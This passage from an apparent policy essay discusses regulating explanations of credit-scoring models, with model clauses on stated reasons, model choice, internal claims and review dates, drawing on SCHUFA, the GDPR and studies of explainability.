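| "We found no such feature." | Supportable within stated limits | A description of the search, and its detection rate on planted features |
| "The network does not represent nationality." | Not supportable | The claim covers every possible decoder, and an auditor can test only some |
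| "Our graph matches the score exactly, so it explains the decision." | Not supportable | Error nodes make the match exact for any transcoder, however poor |
| "The model is fully explained." | Not supportable | No current method limits the effect of the residual on decisions |

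## Writing requirements that current methods can meet

A rule for lenders could require reasons that pass an input test, ban models that people cannot read, or allow opaque models with outcome tests and human review. It could also require graded evidence about a model's internals, or disclosure of what remains unexplained. A rule can combine these options, but the input test is the best foundation because a lender can meet it with any model it can rerun.

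### Reasons that survive an input test

Under this option, a lender may give a factor as a reason only if changing that factor raises the applicant's score. A German court has already ordered something similar. According to *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), the Regional Court of Bayreuth told a credit bureau to disclose how each item of data had entered a score, what weight it had, and "what the score would have been without consideration of" that item.

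Rerunning a credit score without each of its twelve items in turn takes twelve reruns. An order to do this is harder to apply to a neural network, because an item can be removed in more than one way. Suppose an applicant scores 590. Her score might fall to 540 if the lender replaces her salary with zero, but rise to 605 if it uses the average salary instead. Her salary helped her in the first comparison and hurt her in the second, so a rule has to specify the replacement value. It should also cover pairs of items (66 pairs for twelve items), since one item can hide the effect of another.

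Bauer and colleagues point out a legal problem with methods such as SHAP. These methods normally use training data as a baseline, but those data describe other people, and the GDPR limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes. Neither the Bayreuth court nor the CJEU addressed this problem. An input test mostly avoids it, because the lender needs only the applicant's data and a fixed replacement value, which it can calculate once from past applications.

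The rule should specify the test and leave the choice of software to the lender. If it required SHAP, a lender could comply by running SHAP, even if the result was misleading. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) similarly translates the Act's legal requirements into properties such as faithfulness and robustness, then ranks explanation methods by how well they match them.

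### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, because an explanation added to a black box afterwards can misdescribe it. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, name decision trees and generalised additive models as examples of readable models. An additive model has the form

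score = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Each xᵢ is an input, such as utilisation, and each gᵢ is a curve that anyone can plot. The points an applicant loses on utilisation do not depend on her other inputs, so the lender can read the reasons for a refusal from the curves. The model also has no internal space where features could interfere. A scorecard is an additive model whose curves consist of steps.

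A regulation would have to limit the size of such models as well as their type, because nobody could follow a tree with 500 branches. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a suggestion that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes.

The main objection to requiring simple models is that they predict less well. Alcarva measured an AUC of 0.734 for logistic regression and 0.792 for a neural network. This means that if we pair a borrower who defaulted with one who repaid, logistic regression ranks the defaulter as safer in about 27 pairs out of 100, and the network does so in about 21.

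We can roughly translate this into loans. Assume that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the lender sets its pass mark to approve 80% of the people who would repay. The share of defaulters it also approves is then

1 − Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 0.84)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This gives 48% for logistic regression and 38% for the network. About 3,040 of the 20,000 applicants in the data defaulted. On these assumptions, logistic regression would approve some 1,470 of them and the network some 1,150. The simpler model would therefore produce about 320 more bad loans, each of which also leaves a borrower with a debt they can't repay.

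Other lenders may lose less accuracy by using a simpler model. Basic logistic regression gives each input a straight-line effect, and an additive model that allows curves might close part of the accuracy gap with complex models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2023 paper from Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute for the view that complex models do not always predict better. They also cite a proposal to improve both the accuracy and the interpretability of a credit model by constraining its internal logic during training. Rudin argues that the accuracy gap is often negligible when the inputs are meaningful variables, such as income and past arrears.

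Her argument is less convincing for raw payment histories, because the network has to find the meaningful variables in them itself. A lender could use a network only for that step, as Slope does with its payment forecasts, and pass a few predictions with plain meanings to an additive model.

Bauer and colleagues warn that simple models often put people with very different risks in the same class. This can hurt young adults, recent migrants and self-employed people, because a more flexible model might make better predictions from their short or unusual records. A ban on opaque models could therefore make refusal letters clearer but lead lenders to refuse some of these applicants who might otherwise have got the loan.

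Simple models are not necessarily fairer either. Without adjustment, Alcarva's neural network produced more unequal approval rates than logistic regression. The network was then trained with *adversarial debiasing*, which penalises a model if a second model can predict applicants' group from its output. This raised the disadvantaged group's approval rate to 84% of the rate for other applicants, with an AUC of 0.765. Both figures were better than those for the unadjusted logistic regression.

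These results support requiring a comparison rather than banning complex models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers might have to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on alternatives in various scenarios. But a lender that wants to keep its neural network has little reason to build a good simple alternative, so the supervisor should be able to have someone else build one from the same data.

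### SCHUFA's new score

A company can also make its decisions easier to explain by changing the model. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau in the CJEU's 2023 case, did this on 17 March 2026. According to Hallo Wochenende, a regional weekly, one new score replaces six scores for different industries. SCHUFA says the new score adds up points for twelve criteria, ranges from 100 to 999, and is simple enough for consumers to recalculate themselves. IamExpat's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026* lists declined payments and the age of a person's oldest credit card among the criteria. Published counts of the criteria SCHUFA used before range from 100 to 250.

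According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, SCHUFA began its transparency initiative in 2022, before the Court's judgment of December 2023, so the new score is probably not a result of the judgment. SCHUFA's stated reasons are that consumer behaviour has changed since it introduced the previous scores in 2016, and that people want more control over their data.

Bauer and colleagues do find that legal pressure influenced SCHUFA's choice of methods. In Germany, people enforce their right of access in the civil courts, which cannot examine a trade secret without showing it to the opposing party. SCHUFA relies on logistic regression and tree ensembles, and so avoids the risk of having to disclose a sophisticated AI model. The law may therefore have encouraged simpler methods without being the original reason for the new score.

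The change also produced complaints. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) describes people whose ratings fell from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. These people can check that their new points add up, but they can't learn from the sum why their rating fell, because the drop came from replacing one formula with another. A rule should require a company that changes its model to explain the change to anyone whose rating falls, ideally by calculating both scores from the same data.

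A public explanation tool also reaches only the people who use it, while reasons in a refusal letter at least reach everyone who is refused. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports on a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and barely understood how it works.

By SCHUFA's count, about a quarter of the companies that used its industry scores had moved to the new score, and it expected about half to do so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before switching. A readable bureau score also does not make a loan decision readable if the bank feeds the score into a neural network together with a year of transactions.

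### Outcome tests and human review

Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want from automated systems are difficult, if not impossible, to extract, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead. An advantage of this approach for neural networks is that a supervisor can count defaults and compare approval rates without knowing anything about the network's internal features.

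Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing guidelines on model risk set stricter requirements for riskier models and tend to rate unexplainable models as riskier, so explanations matter most for the models that are hardest to explain. They suggest that supervisors could address this by granting waivers to complex models that perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The views are their own, although the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published the paper.

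The waiver would apply only if the model fell slightly short of the explainability standard, and would depend on how risky the model's use was. The bank would have to regularly test whether the model's outputs remain stable, and might need "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations. For models that calculate a bank's required capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce that requirement.

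These safeguards mostly protect the bank and its customers as a group. If a bureau has wrongly recorded a debt against one applicant, an outcome test will count her refusal among thousands of others, and she will need the bank to give her a specific reason for the refusal so that she can discover the error. A bank supervisor also can't waive her rights under the GDPR or the ECOA. Outcome tests should therefore supplement individual reasons.

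Human review is often a weak safeguard. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop, as Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which public authorities relied on opaque risk assessments that contributed to discrimination against families.

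A lender with 40,000 refusals a year could spend five minutes reviewing each one with only about 3,300 hours of work, or roughly two full-time jobs. But an employee who sees only a score has little chance of finding a mistake in five minutes. A supervisor can test the review by adding 50 files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only five, the lender should not be allowed to count the review as a safeguard.

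Accountability requires a named executive who answers for the results, such as the share of letters that fail an input test. That executive needs enough information from the model's supplier. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

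### Internal evidence and the unexplained part

Evidence about a model's internals can show what input and outcome tests leave unclear, such as whether a network infers nationality and uses the inference. But requiring it from every lender for every model version would be expensive, and few supervisors could assess the evidence. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisory staff may find even inherently interpretable models challenging.

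A narrower rule would require internal evidence only when a lender makes a claim about its model's internals or when another test gives the authority grounds for suspicion. A lender could then avoid most of the work of producing this evidence by making no such claims. This is acceptable as long as its stated reasons still have to pass the input test and the authority can still examine the model.

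Lenders could also share the cost. Bauer and colleagues propose an intermediary that would store lenders' models and training data, explain individual decisions to applicants, and report to supervisors on how each model behaves overall. It could be a public agency, which might be slow and short of expertise, or a company, which would have a conflict of interest if lenders paid it. The lender would still owe its own explanation under the GDPR, and would have a good reason to check its letters because an applicant could use any contradiction between the two explanations against it.

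A lender that discloses what its explanation leaves out at least doesn't claim more confidence than it has. Current methods have trouble with this. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially on correctness and on estimating confidence.

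The rule should fix the measure, because a lender could otherwise report only explained variance. The supervisor should receive the number of decisions that change when the model runs on the explained part alone. An applicant could receive something simpler:

> Correcting the two factors named above would have raised your score by 24 of the 30 points you needed.

She can see from the missing six points that fixing those two factors would not have been enough. The lender can calculate this by rerunning the model, without examining its internal workings.

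### The "regulatory fiction" debate

Górski argues that technical explanations produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with transparency rules but the consumer gains nothing. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. We expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired during the trial. Górski wants lenders to provide the equivalent justification.

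*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic. It calls explanation rights a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning.

Others think the right to an explanation can still work. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues that complexity does not automatically rule out a meaningful explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) criticises Article 86 of the AI Act as weakly enforceable, but argues that a right adapted to its context can protect people. Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026) bases the duty to explain on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to design data protection into their systems. Under that approach, a lender would have to plan how to explain its model before using it.

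Court decisions give Górski's charge some support. He cites a 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam court of appeal required a company to disclose only the general weights of its factors, not how they had worked in the individual case. A lender could comply with such a ruling without telling an applicant why it refused her. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025), which examines cases from across the EU, also treats the scope and content of the right as open questions. However, the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment has since extended the right to the result in the individual case, which makes a purely general answer much harder to defend.

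The charge is fair when a letter only lists attribution values. It is much weaker against a statement such as "with regular salary payments you would have scored 640", which an applicant can understand and an examiner can check. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts expect from explanations, treats comprehensibility as a condition for legal validity. A supervisor could test whether people understand the letters by giving a sample to 50 people without financial training and asking which fact they would dispute and what evidence they would send.

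Lenders could also add the justification that Górski wants. He points to European data protection guidelines under which a company should explain why the categories of data it uses are relevant. A lender that cites irregular income could add a sentence on why irregular income predicts missed payments, provided the factor has first passed the input test.

### Five model clauses

Some existing guidance sets standards that no one can meet. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a purchased model unfit for purpose if the bank that bought it does not fully understand it. Taken literally, this rules out every large neural network from an outside supplier.

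Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), was more flexible in its guideline on model risk, E-23. The 2023 draft expected validators to ensure that a model is understandable to "relevant stakeholders". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite the draft for its general requirement that how a model reached an outcome be explainable, and they warn that deep learning may not meet this requirement if it is read strictly. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. OSFI's paper with the Global Risk Institute is more practical, making the level of explanation depend on what needs explaining, the audience, the stakes and the model's complexity. The OCC's framework in the United States avoids the difficulty by setting no new requirements for banks.

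The clauses below set requirements that a lender can meet and an examiner can check. The numbers are examples that a rule-maker would need to adjust to the scoring scale and the market.

| Subject | Model clause | Badly worded version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasons | A lender may state a factor as a reason only if the score rises by at least 5 points when the lender changes that factor to its median among applicants who just passed and reruns the model version that decided. If factors have this effect only in combination, the lender must name them together. It must also name any factor with a larger effect than one it has named. | The letter must state exactly how the model reasoned. |
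| 2. Choice of model | A lender may use a model other than a scorecard, an additive model or a single tree with at most 20 leaves only if it predicts better than the best of these built from the same data. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC on new applicants must be at least 0.02. | A lender may use a neural network only if it can explain the network's entire computation. |
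| 3. Internal claims | A lender that makes a claim about a feature inside its model must state the claim level, the layers, the applicants tested and any decoder class used. It must report the same test on at least 19 random directions. | The lender must prove that its model does not represent nationality. |
| 4. Unexplained part | A lender that relies on a reconstruction of its model's internals must report to the supervisor how many decisions change when the model runs on the reconstruction. It must give separate figures for applicants within 20 points of the pass mark. | The lender must leave no part of the model unexplained. |
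| 5. Review date | The authority must review clauses 3 and 4 by 1 January 2029. It must do so earlier if, in an independent trial, a method finds at least 59 of 61 hidden dependencies planted in copies of credit models, and reports one in at most 3 of 61 copies without any. | From 1 January 2029, lenders must detect every hidden dependency in their models. |

Clause 1 also works for models that read raw payments, but the lender then has to record how it changed the factor, such as how it evened out irregular deposits. The clause also forces the lender to keep the old model version.

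The margin in clause 2 determines how much accuracy a lender has to give up for a readable model. Alcarva's neural network beat logistic regression by 0.058 and would probably qualify, unless an additive model did much better than logistic regression. Nubank's published comparison would not show whether nuFormer qualifies, because it tested nuFormer against a tree ensemble, which is not one of the simple models in the clause. A rule-maker who worries more about excluding people with short credit histories could choose a smaller margin.

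Clauses 3 and 4 apply only to lenders that make internal claims or rely on a reconstruction. The separate figures in clause 4 matter because a small reconstruction error rarely changes the decision for applicants far from the pass mark. An overall rate of 1% could hide a rate of 10% among borderline applicants.

The numbers in clause 5 come from a simple calculation. A method that finds 90% of planted dependencies would miss two or fewer out of 61 only about 4.9% of the time. Passing the trial is therefore good evidence that a method's true detection rate is above 90%, well above the 58% of the best tool in *AuditBench*. A clean result from such a method would lower an assessor's initial suspicion of 10% to about 1%. The limit on false alarms is necessary because a method that flagged every model would find every planted dependency.

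If a method passed the trial, the authority would review it before deciding whether to require its use, because planted dependencies may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. During the review, the authority could try the method on lenders' own models and check its findings with paired applications.
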